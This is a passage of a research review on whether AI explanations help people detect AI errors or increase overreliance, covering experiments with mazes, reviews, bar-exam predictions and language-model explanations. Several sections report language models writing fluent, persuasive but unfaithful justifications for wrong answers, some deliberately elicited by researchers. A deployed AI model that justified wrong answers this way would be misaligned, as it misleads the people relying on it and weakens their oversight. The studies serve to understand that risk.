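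Some participants worked alone, and the rest saw the AI's answer and its confidence score. One group saw only that answer and score. A second group also saw reasons for the answer, given as highlighted words for the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions. A third saw reasons for both the AI's answer and its second choice. A fourth always saw reasons for the AI's answer, but saw reasons for its second choice only when the AI's confidence was low. An experimenter wrote or selected the explanations for the logic questions and, in one additional group, for the reviews.

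People helped by the AI outperformed both the AI and unaided people in all three tasks. But showing them explanations along with the AI's confidence score did not help significantly more than showing the score alone. On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82% of the time, people who saw the score 89%, and people who also saw reasons for the AI's answer 88%. Explanations that an experimenter selected did no better than those from the software.

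The overall figures combine two opposite effects. Reasons for the AI's answer made participants more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. The persuasive text in the Bayesian example would have the same effect.

The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, participants who saw its reasons did about 5% better than those who saw only the score. Bansal and colleagues found that most of these mistakes were on reviews that most people could judge correctly alone. They suspect that participants, who got feedback after each review, saw the AI fail on easy ones and learned to rely on it less.

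When the AI's confidence was low, showing reasons for its second choice led participants to agree with it less often but did not raise their accuracy. This may be because most of the AI's low-confidence answers were still right. For each kind of review, it was right in 18 of the 25 cases with lower confidence, compared with 24 of the 25 with higher confidence. An evaluator who becomes more sceptical of all 25 lower-confidence cases will reject many right answers along with the seven wrong ones. Scepticism improves accuracy only if people can find the errors, and the extra reasons evidently did not help them enough with that.

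Participants nevertheless liked the experimenter's explanations. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw a version that varied with the AI's confidence found the AI helpful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence score. The figures were 65% and 49% for book reviews, and 63% and 45% for logic questions. As with the meal photographs described earlier, a developer who relied on users' opinions would have overestimated the explanations' benefit.

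### Mazes in which the check is easy or hard

The explanations for beer reviews and incomes gave people reasons but seldom a way to check whether the answer was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes because people can check a route through a maze, and the researchers could change how much effort checking took. Participants had to say which of four exits could be reached from the start. Easy mazes had 10 squares on each side, medium ones 25 and hard ones 50. A simulated AI chose the right exit for 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies.

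Four exits also make overreliance easier to detect, because someone who guesses will agree with a quarter of the AI's mistakes by luck, compared with half if there were only two possible answers.

In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants saw only the AI's answer, and half also saw a highlighted path to the exit it had chosen. The path crossed a wall whenever the answer was wrong and was otherwise correct, so anyone who followed it carefully could find every error. The highlighted path reduced overreliance only in the hard mazes, where it also made people more accurate. The estimated reduction is a coefficient of 1.74 in a statistical model (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76), and it does not translate directly into percentage points.

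In a second experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues gave 170 new participants the same path in words, such as "left, up, right". In medium and hard mazes, people overrelied more with the written directions than with the highlighted line. The written directions made no difference compared with the AI's answer alone, at any level of difficulty. This fits the cost-benefit account, because the directions gave the same information as the line but took more work to use. It is also some evidence against the heuristic account. A long list of steps might look like thorough reasoning, but it did not make people accept more wrong answers than the AI's answer alone did.

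Next, the researchers made errors as obvious as they could. If the AI's path crossed a wall, everything after the crossing turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. This shows that people will reject an answer if they can see at once that it is wrong. But designers can learn little from it about how to make errors visible, because a system that could detect where its own path broke the rules could discard the answer without asking anyone. The group was also small, and the researchers compared it with people they had recruited for the earlier experiments.

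In a fourth experiment, 114 people solved hard mazes for a bonus of one cent per right answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was higher, and also when they had the highlighted path. Finally, 76 people could choose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and fewer credits for solving it with an explanation. They were willing to give up about 17 more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted path than for written directions.

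These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance under favourable conditions. The explanations revealed every error, and participants needed no special knowledge to see the errors. Highlighted words in a review do not reveal every error, nor do they let people see errors without special knowledge. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that real systems do not provide such perfect explanations.

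In *The effects of explanations on automation bias*, Vered, Livni and colleagues (2023) also used a task with its own rules, a version of the game Coloured Trails, along with a simulated radiology task. They tested several forms of explanation based on principles from cognitive psychology. None reduced the errors from relying too heavily on the system, and some increased them. Participants nonetheless finished faster and were often more accurate overall, without finding the work more demanding. Overreliance and accuracy can rise together, as in the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time.

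### Do explanations make people abandon correct answers?

Wrong advice does the most damage when an evaluator accepts it over their own correct answer. In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) counted these cases separately. They asked 200 people whether cars were worth more or less than $15,000. Each participant judged 12 cars with advice from an AI classifier and received no feedback. The classifier was 98% accurate, so the researchers altered some of its input data to make it right only half the time. The AI's answer was shown to 102 participants along with how much each feature of the car had contributed to it, while the other 98 saw only the answer.

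Across both groups, following the AI led the average participant to correct 0.60 wrong answers and abandon 1.00 right ones. The advice therefore left them with about 0.4 fewer right answers out of 12, which is unsurprising because the AI was no more accurate than a coin toss.

The explanations themselves had little effect. The correlation between seeing them and abandoning correct answers was 0.105, or about 0.3 more abandoned answers per person over the 12 cars. This correlation is not statistically significant in a sample of 200. The correlation between seeing explanations and correcting mistakes was 0.039.

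Matschak and colleagues base their warning about explanations on a longer chain of associations. Participants who saw explanations rated the AI as somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent also considered it more competent and more responsible for the outcome. Participants who held these two views abandoned more correct answers. But among people with similar views of the AI's competence and responsibility, those who found it more transparent abandoned fewer. Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency directly helps people resist bad advice, but that greater trust and a reduced sense of responsibility outweigh this benefit.

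The experiment establishes only the first link in this chain, though the whole chain is plausible, because the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations. They measured perceived transparency, trust and responsibility with a questionnaire after the task, when someone who had often followed the AI might describe it as competent in order to justify having done so.

Matschak and colleagues also suggest that transparency increases bad reliance more readily than good reliance, because its effects through trust and responsibility were significant only for abandoned correct answers. But perceived transparency had almost the same total association with abandoned correct answers (0.173) as with corrected mistakes (0.174), so people who found the AI transparent seem to have been more willing to follow it in general.

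### Accurate but irrelevant information

In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) tested whether people trust a model more when its explanation contains more material, even if that material does not help them evaluate the model. They use "trust junk", a term they borrowed from earlier work on data visualisation, to mean content that increases trust without any meaningful connection to how the model works.

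Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, which US lawyers must take before they can practise. Its only rule was to predict that Black men would fail and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates in the data had passed, this rule was right 93.7% of the time. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

Each of 83 participants reviewed eight candidates and judged whether each would pass. They saw different amounts of information, all of it true. One group of 28 saw the candidate's profile, the model's prediction and a note on who had developed the model. A second group of 27 also saw statistics about the model's accuracy. The remaining 28 saw all of this plus charts that compared the candidate with others and profiles of three similar candidates. These three profiles gave actual exam results instead of the model's predictions,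 which helped to hide the rule.

| Measure | Full set of material | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 82.6% | 69.5% in the other two groups |
| Share of errors in which participants followed the model | 89.3% | 75.3% in the other two groups |
| Trust score | 25.3 | 16.8 with the least material |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 34.2 | 26.4 in the other two groups |

Participants who saw more material were also less likely to notice the discrimination. Twelve of the 28 who saw the least mentioned a problem with race or gender in the model's predictions. The proportion was lower in the other two groups, and no participant in any group worked out the rule. On a seven-point scale of racial fairness, participants who saw the least material gave an average rating of 3.9, compared with 4.8 in each of the other groups. Ratings of gender bias, general bias and ethics did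 not differ significantly between the groups.

Some of the additional trust may have been reasonable, since a model with 93.7% accuracy deserves a good deal of trust, at least from someone who doesn't know how many candidates pass. But participants who saw the accuracy statistics without the charts and profiles did not clearly trust or follow the model more than those who saw none of these. Agreement increased only among participants who saw the charts and similar candidates, which contained no information about the rule. High accuracy is also not evidence that a model treats racial groups fairly.

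The experiment comes close to the placebic comparison that Eiband and colleagues recommended, except that the extra material was real information about the candidates. It supports the heuristic account better than the maze results do, possibly because someone with a highlighted path could check the exit, while studying the charts could not reveal how the model made its predictions. Correll and colleagues added the charts and profiles at the same time, so their results do not show whether the amount of material mattered or one particular part of it.

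### Separating an explanation's effect from the prediction's

In most of these experiments, people see a prediction and its explanation together. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, showed the prediction first and the explanation afterwards. Twenty-seven master's students in science and technology subjects worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, choosing the picture that completed a pattern. They gave an answer and rated their confidence before any help, after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. For some puzzles the explanation was a heatmap showing which parts of the image had most affected a classifier's output. For others it was a few lines of text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers told the students that the AI was right about 76% of the time.

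| | Before help | After the prediction | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The prediction made students more accurate, but their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation, and then only slightly. The explanation did not improve their accuracy further. Researchers who measured only confidence would have credited the explanation with an improvement that came from the prediction.

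Cohen and colleagues also looked at the 206 cases in which a student's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was wrong, students were right in 33.67% of cases both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy did not change significantly (64.81% before, 62.04% after). In these puzzles, the explanations did not help students notice the AI's errors or lead them to accept more of its right answers.

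The gradual procedure may have contributed to this result. By the time students saw an explanation, they had answered the puzzle twice, and they may have been reluctant to change their minds again. Their initial confidence certainly affected whether they adopted the AI's conflicting answer. They did so in 81.8% of cases when they were initially least confident and in 35.9% when they were most confident.

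A second experiment avoided repeated answers by assigning 100 students to different kinds of help. Each student was given ten puzzles, and the AI answered six of them correctly. Students without help were right 24.6% of the time, while those who saw the AI's answer were right 53.5% to 60.5% of the time. Scores did not differ significantly by whether the answer came alone or with an explanation, a heatmap or a list of probabilities.

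The results were quite different for LSAT logic questions. Eighty students answered ten questions each, and the AI was again right about six of them. The explanations came either from ChatGPT-5 or from the set Bansal and colleagues wrote for their experiment.

| What students saw | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
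| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5 explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with ChatGPT-5's explanations were the only group to score higher than the AI's 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, and a useful explanation has to produce both effects. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument suits a verbal problem because the reader does not have to translate words into shapes. Similarly, under the verifiability account, a written argument suits such a problem because readers can compare each step with the question in front of them.

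Each group had only 20 students. With four wrong AI answers per student, 47.5% means 38 of 80 errors corrected, compared with 22 of 80 for the students who saw only the AI's answer. Even at 47.5%, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected. The paper also reports identical test statistics for the differences in accuracy and in error correction, so one of the two may be a reporting mistake. The gap in accuracy is still large enough to be interesting, but the experiment needs to be repeated with more people.

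### Reviews that pool many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, people with an AI performed worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did better where people alone outperformed the AI, and worse where the AI outperformed people. The average covers many kinds of AI assistance, with and without explanations, so it mainly shows how rarely people and AI together outperform both alone. An explanation could improve people's decisions considerably and still leave them less accurate than the AI, as in the early experiments that Bansal and colleagues criticised.

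In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies to examine how automation bias appears when people work with modern AI and which mental processes influence it. They warn that overly technical or overly simple explanations may reinforce misplaced trust. This warning is consistent with the charts in the bar-exam experiment, but a review of studies on automation bias cannot be used to estimate the average effect of explanations on accuracy.

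With both reviews, readers still need to look at individual tasks. An average over highlighted mazes, where the explanations reveal errors, and highlighted beer reviews, where they mostly do not, would depend on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run.

### Do long series of cases cause overreliance?

*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023) raises the objection that these experiments may partly cause the overreliance they measure. Participants judge many similar cases in a row, and this alone may make them complacent. Someone who has read 40 beer reviews may stop examining the AI's reasons, even if they would have examined them for a single important decision.

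The experiments differ widely in length, as the table shows. Practice cases are not included.

| Experiment | Cases per person | Effect of explanations on reliance on wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, incomes | 40 | no clear change in reliance overall |
| Bansal and colleagues, beer reviews | 50 | more errors when the AI was wrong |
| Bansal and colleagues, book reviews | 50 | fewer errors when the AI was wrong |
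| Bansal and colleagues, LSAT | 20 | more errors when the AI was wrong |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, easy and medium mazes | 30 | no clear change |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues, hard mazes | 15 | less overreliance |
| Matschak and colleagues, car prices | 12 | slight, non-significant increase |
| Correll and colleagues, bar exam | 8 | more overreliance |
| Cohen and colleagues, LSAT | 10 | more corrections with ChatGPT-5's explanations |

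The length of the task cannot be the only cause, because participants who judged just eight law graduates still relied heavily on a bad model. Length also does not easily explain differences between groups within an experiment. Participants who saw the full set of charts judged as many graduates as those who saw none, so boredom should have affected both groups about equally.

The objection is stronger against findings that explanations did not help. Participants who have stopped reading explanations cannot benefit from them, so a long series could make a useful explanation look useless, and the experiments on incomes and reviews were the longest. Fatigue could also be why explanations helped people who solved 15 hard mazes but not those who solved 30 easier ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues had shortened the hard series so that both took about the same time, which makes fatigue a less likely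 cause but does not rule it out.

Shorter experiments, however, give people little chance to learn when an AI tends to fail. The participants who resisted the AI's mistakes on book reviews had 50 cases and feedback after each one. To separate complacency from learning, an experimenter would have to vary the number of cases and the presence of explanations independently, while keeping the task and the kind of AI error the same. The appropriate length also depends on the job. An analyst who checks flagged payments all day sees far more similar cases than any of these participants, so a long series may represent that work better. Even eight cases may be too many to represent the situation of someone who consults an AI about a single unusual loan application.

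## Experiments with explanations written by language models

The words highlighted to explain a classifier's decision at least come from a calculation about that classifier, but a language model writes an explanation the same way it writes any other text. It can therefore justify a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, and its explanation does not necessarily describe how it reached the answer. In the terms of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, such an explanation can be plausible (people find it coherent and easy to understand) without being faithful.

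Many readers do not make this distinction. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. Nine thought its responses described, at least to some extent, how it had arrived at its answers. Some of the nine based this on the step-by-step layout, others on the sources. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed. One said ChatGPT was just "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". A reader who thinks the text describes how the model reached its answer may treat a tidy derivation as evidence for that answer, although the model could have written an equally tidy one for a different answer.

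### Equally convincing reasons for right and wrong answers

In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. A fictional assistant called Theta answered each question and was right half the time. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. To get explanations for wrong answers, the researchers asked ChatGPT (GPT-4o) why the wrong answer was correct.

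When there were no sources, participants gave Theta's justifications an average of 5.52 out of 7 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Their impression of an explanation's quality therefore told them almost nothing about whether the answer was right. The explanations raised agreement with right answers from 67.2% to 78.2%, and with wrong answers from 78.2% to 82.8%. (Agreement with wrong answers was high from the start because the researchers had picked questions on which people tend to guess wrong.)

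Participants could also write a follow-up question. For right answers, the share who did so fell from 71.4% without an explanation to 28.2% with one. For wrong answers, it fell almost as far, from 65.3% to 27.6%. This resembles the feedback that the cost-benefit account allows for, in which an explanation raises trust and so weakens the motive to check. A less worrying possibility is that many participants would only have asked "why?", which the explanation had already answered.

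Developers often tune language models on people's ratings of their responses, and people prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why the models' explanations are long and detailed. The preferences that lead evaluators to accept an explanation have therefore also helped to shape it.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* tested whether explanations written in a more persuasive style persuade people more. The 320 participants predicted either whether someone in the US census earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. Each participant judged 20 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right. GPT-4o made a prediction for every case, and was right about 72% to 76% of the time for incomes and 67% to 69% for students. One group saw only these predictions. The others also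 saw an explanation that GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations appeared word by word to discourage people from skipping them.

Participants followed the AI more often when its predictions came with neutral explanations than when they came alone. Mildly persuasive explanations had a similar effect, but it was not statistically significant, and the effect weakened with extremely persuasive ones. Persuasive language was evidently unnecessary, and too much of it may have put some readers off. Explanations in all three styles averaged about the same length, so these differences are not due to longer explanations raising confidence.

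Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44), and the researchers found no sign that explanations changed how well participants' confidence matched their accuracy. About 30% of participants outperformed the AI when they saw only its predictions, 31% when they saw neutral explanations, and 23% to 24% when they saw persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance. Participants took much longer to decide after reading the extremely persuasive text.

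### How accuracy can rise without better error detection

Explanations did improve decisions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, in which 240 people judged whether used cars on a German website were reasonably priced or overpriced. The language model GPT-5.1 judged each car three times, once from the photographs, once from specifications such as mileage and age, and once from both together. All participants saw the combined verdict. Half also saw the two separate verdicts, and half of each group saw explanations. Each participant judged 16 cars without feedback. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict matched the verdict of three independent car experts for 75% of them.

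| Share of right final decisions | Combined verdict only | Separate verdicts too |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 61.8% | 63.1% |
| With explanations | 63.9% | 66.9% |

Because the task was yes-or-no, the researchers used this share to measure appropriate reliance. Explanations raised it by 2.1 percentage points for people who saw only the combined verdict and by 3.8 points for those who saw all three. The overall effect was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned in advance (p = 0.025).

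Yet the effect of explanations on how often participants followed the AI did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. They followed right advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. They followed wrong advice 60.0% of the time without explanations and 62.3% with them, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Both results can be true because 75% of the advice was right. When people follow more of both the right and the wrong advice, they gain more right decisions than they lose, as in the earlier example of an AI that is right 80% of the time. If explanations raised the acceptance of right and wrong advice by four percentage points each, accuracy would rise by 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 4 = 2 points.

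With the actual figures, accuracy rises by 0.75 × 4.7 − 0.25 × 2.3, or about 2.95 points, which is the average of the 2.1 and 3.8 above. Participants' rate of following advice rose by about 4.1 points overall. If that rise had been the same for right and wrong advice, accuracy would have improved by about two points. So roughly two thirds of the improvement requires no better judgment of the advice. The rest depends on the gap between 4.7 and 2.3, which may be due to chance. Accepting more advice helped here because participants were poor at choosing when to overrule the AI. They overruled it in 30.5% of cases, and the AI had been right in more than two thirds of those. Even the best group remained below the 75% accuracy that people would have reached by accepting all the advice.

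When the separate verdicts agreed, showing them had a similar effect, raising acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. When they conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Because of how the researchers had selected the cars, the AI was no more accurate when its verdicts agreed than when they conflicted. Participants had no way of knowing this, and agreement between two appraisers is ordinarily some evidence that they are right. But here the same model had made both appraisals and could have made the same mistake twice.

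### Sources and documents

Kim and colleagues found a more useful effect when Theta gave links to sources. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the first two, assuming that people would behave the same way with a more accurate assistant.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
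| Followed wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Right final answers if the AI is right 50% of the time | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |
| Right final answers if the AI is right 90% of the time | 62.7% | 72.1% | 69.2% | 74.2% |

Sources alone raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, and the difference between these two effects was statistically significant (p = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. By the same calculation as before, adding the explanation is therefore better than giving sources alone only if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time.

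People opened a source in only about a quarter of the cases when they could, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Careful people may have been more likely to click, so this gap is weaker evidence than the comparison between answers with and without sources, which the researchers assigned at random. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. Some participants said that the mere presence of links made an answer more credible, which would do harm if the links were poor. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites earlier evidence that citations can raise trust even when they support the answer only weakly.

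*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made the evidence much easier to reach. Its 208 participants each assessed eight claims from fact-checking websites, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants could click to read two documents on which it had based the verdict, without leaving the window. The researchers left out the names of the documents' publishers and told participants to consider all the evidence reasonably reliable.

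One group saw only the verdict and the certainty score, restated in a sentence. A second group also read reasons for the verdict, and a third read reasons for the model's certainty or uncertainty, such as a conflict between the two documents. Both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised parts of the documents. For the windmill claim, according to one passage, a well-placed windmill could repay the energy "in three years or less". The AI was right about half of the claims.

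In trial sessions, the researchers had asked people whether each claim was true, but people tended to read the documents and ignore the AI. The researchers therefore changed the options to "use the AI's prediction" or "do more research" and set a limit of five minutes per claim.

| | No explanation | Reasons for the verdict | Reasons for the certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right predictions | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
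| Used wrong predictions | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Opened all documents | 83% | 57% | 55% |
| Usefulness of the explanation (1 to 7) | 4.70 | 5.12 | 4.98 |

All three groups used correct predictions about twice as often as incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants said they based their decision on the documents for 67.8% of claims and on the explanation for 51.8%. People who were given explanations opened fewer documents, so the explanations partly replaced the documents. Some participants said they spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. Others found the reasons for uncertainty contradictory and confusing.

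Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can consult the evidence. Their results are compatible with this, but every participant had the documents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened without them. It also doesn't show that explanations had no effect. As in the used-car experiment, participants used both right and wrong predictions slightly more often when they saw reasons for the verdict, and a sample of this size could easily miss a real difference of four points. People may have used so few of the AI's wrong predictions partly because they could choose "do more research", which is easier than declaring the AI wrong.

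Participants used 62.6% of the predictions with high certainty and 46.5% of those with low certainty. The researchers had balanced correct and incorrect predictions across certainty levels, so the certainty score did not indicate whether a prediction was right. Participants also looked for signs of quality in the documents. They did not know who the publisher was, so some gave more credit to documents that contained statistics.

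The correlation of 0.425 between trust and reliance mentioned earlier comes from this experiment, which is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*. But Warren and colleagues report negative correlations within each of the three groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The overall correlation could then be positive only if the groups differed greatly, and they did not differ significantly in trust or reliance. At least one of the figures is probably wrong, so the experiment is weak evidence about how trust relates to reliance.

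### Contradictions and quoted clues

An explanation can also expose a wrong answer by contradicting it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one of Theta's answers was that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained such a contradiction. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

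The researchers did not randomly assign the contradictions, which arose on their own in only three explanations, so the difference may partly reflect the questions. About seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation contradicted. The texts were under 180 words and required no special knowledge, so contradictions in longer or more technical texts would presumably be harder to notice.

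Quotations can also help by letting a reader compare the explanation with the question. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams with AI systems. Other people built the 16 systems for the tournament, using models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. On some questions, the players agreed on a guess, saw two systems' answers, confidence scores and explanations, and then chose the team's final answer. The first guess was right 42.8% of the time, and the final answer was right 81.7% of the time. Picking one of the two AI answers at random would have been right 59.4% of the time.

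When an explanation cited specific clues from the question, teams abandoned wrong guesses 12% more often. In one game, a system agreed with the players' guess with 95% confidence, while another proposed a different answer with 80% confidence. The players trusted the second system's citation more because it referred to the text of the question, so they switched to its answer, which was correct.

This result is a correlation, as Gor and colleagues acknowledge. Systems that cite clues well may also answer better, or they may cite them well on easier questions. Explanations also seem to have had little influence on most decisions. An observer who coded recordings of the games attributed 54.8% of revised answers to agreement between the AI systems, 35.0% to the players' own knowledge, and only 4.4% to an explanation.

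Using the same data, Gor and colleagues measured 57 features of each explanation and tested how well each feature alone predicted whether players chose the explanation and whether it accompanied a right answer. The best predictors of a right answer were how well the explanation showed understanding of the question (76% of cases classified correctly) and how coherent its reasoning was (72%), both as scored by a language model. Surface features, such as quotations (70%) and overlapping words (63%), were better predictors of the players' choices. Only grounding in evidence was among the six best predictors of both outcomes. Players under time pressure can see a quotation at once, but judging whether the reasoning is coherent takes longer and may require knowing the subject.

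### Showing the model's reasoning

Some systems also show the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, called a chain of thought, or a summary of it. This text looks more like a record of the model's work than an explanation written afterwards does, but it may not be a faithful one. Fok and Weld argued that, for a person who has to judge the answer, being able to check the steps matters more than whether they are faithful. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, students judged mathematical answers no better when they could read the reasoning, even though steps in mathematics should be relatively easy to check.

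An experimenter has to vary the quality of the reasoning and its presentation separately to find out what readers respond to. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) does this by varying whether reasoning chains contain errors and how confident they sound. If confident wording raised trust as much for flawed chains as for sound ones, readers would be responding to tone.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compares different ways of presenting a model's explanations. Participants in five randomly assigned groups saw eight problems from physics, chemistry and mathematics. One group saw the full reasoning text and another saw a summary of it. Participants rated their trust and said whether the reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. A "yes" shows only that they felt they understood, because readers can't tell whether the text describes what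 the model did.

### Which features helped people tell right from wrong

The next table shows how much each feature changed the acceptance of right and wrong advice, in percentage points. The last column uses the earlier break-even formula to show how accurate the AI must be for the feature to raise accuracy. For the fact-checking experiment, it treats a decision to do more research as a rejection.

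| Feature | Right advice | Wrong advice | Raises accuracy if the AI is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation without sources (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 | +4.6 | more than 29% of the time |
| Explanation of a car's price (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | +4.7 | +2.3 | more than 33% of the time |
| Reasons for a verdict (Warren and colleagues) | +3.3 | +4.0 | more than 55% of the time |
| Visible agreement between two verdicts (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*) | +9.2 | +12.5 | more than 58% of the time |
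| Reasons for a model's certainty (Warren and colleagues) | −1.4 | −3.4 | less than 71% of the time |
| Sources without an explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +6.2 | −10.0 | any share of the time |

The thresholds are rough, especially for the fact-checking experiment, in which both changes may be due to chance. But the contrast between sources and the other features is large. Explanations, agreement between verdicts and high certainty scores all made people more willing to accept the AI's answer, and none clearly helped them reject its errors. Sources did help people reject errors, probably because people could compare them with the answer. The contradictions worked in a similar way, since readers could compare one sentence with another. These results fit the verifiability account, although only the evidence on sources comes from a randomised comparison.

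### Do the results carry over to newer models?

Most of these experiments used models that developers have since replaced. Kim and colleagues collected their responses from GPT-4o in the summer of 2024, and the persuasive explanations date from March 2025. Qwen2.5-14B was a modest model even when it was released. GPT-5.1, which judged the cars, was the most recent model.

Experimenters usually decided how often the AI would be wrong, so we can't infer much about current systems from how often people reached the right answer. The effect of written explanations on readers is more likely to carry over. GPT-5.1's explanations raised acceptance much as GPT-4o's had. The researchers who tested persuasive explanations also gave the same prompts to newer models, compared the texts, and did not expect substantially different results.

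The contradictions may help evaluators less with newer models. If a model contradicts itself less often, evaluators lose one of the few signs of error an explanation can contain, and the remaining wrong answers come with consistent reasons. Higher accuracy also makes overreliance harder to notice. If an AI is right 95% of the time and explanations raise acceptance of both right and wrong advice by four percentage points, evaluators' accuracy would rise by 3.6 points even though they would accept more of the AI's errors.

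## Trials with experienced evaluators

The participants in most of these experiments knew little about the cases they judged. Someone who reads scans or screens funding proposals for a living can compare an explanation with years of similar cases, so checking it should take less effort and expose more errors. Both the cost-benefit and the verifiability accounts therefore predict that explanations help experts more than lay people. But experts have firmer opinions, which may lead them to dismiss advice that is better than their own judgment. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) cites earlier work in which experts fell back on their own expertise while novices over-relied on the tool.

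Many trials with professionals have no group that sees the AI's advice without its explanation, so they cannot show what the explanation adds.

### Screening proposals for MIT Solve

MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs competitions for technology that tackles social problems. Its staff reject about half the entries at a first screening, and outside judges assess the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, a 2024 working paper by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment with 48 entries to that year's health equity competition. In total, 228 people made 3,002 pass-or-reject decisions, so about 63 people judged each entry.

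Screeners checked each application against five criteria: whether it was complete and intelligible, whether a prototype existed, whether the proposal addressed the competition's question, whether it used technology, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside judge's time. Solve's staff considered the first and last criteria subjective and the other three objective.

GPT-4 assessed every entry on each criterion, with examples from the previous year's decisions in its prompt. It wrote a rationale of about 200 words and estimated the entry's chance of passing as a percentage. The researchers set the pass mark at 75% because the organisers wanted to reject more than half the entries. GPT-4 passed 20 entries and rejected 28.

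The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI advice, GPT-4's verdicts alone, and GPT-4's verdicts with its reasons. A timer counted down from two and a half minutes for each application, which left little time to compare GPT-4's reasons with the application itself.

Of the 228 screeners, 72 were experts: 20 members of Solve's staff and 52 of its reviewers and other affiliates. The other 156, the "community screeners", were 113 business undergraduates and 43 members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates from low-income families. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes all 228 as "experienced evaluators", but this is true of fewer than a third of them.

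The table shows how often screeners made the same decision as GPT-4. Screeners without AI advice never saw GPT-4's decision, so their figures show how often they agreed with it independently.

| | No AI advice | Verdicts | Verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Entries GPT-4 passed | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Entries GPT-4 rejected | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

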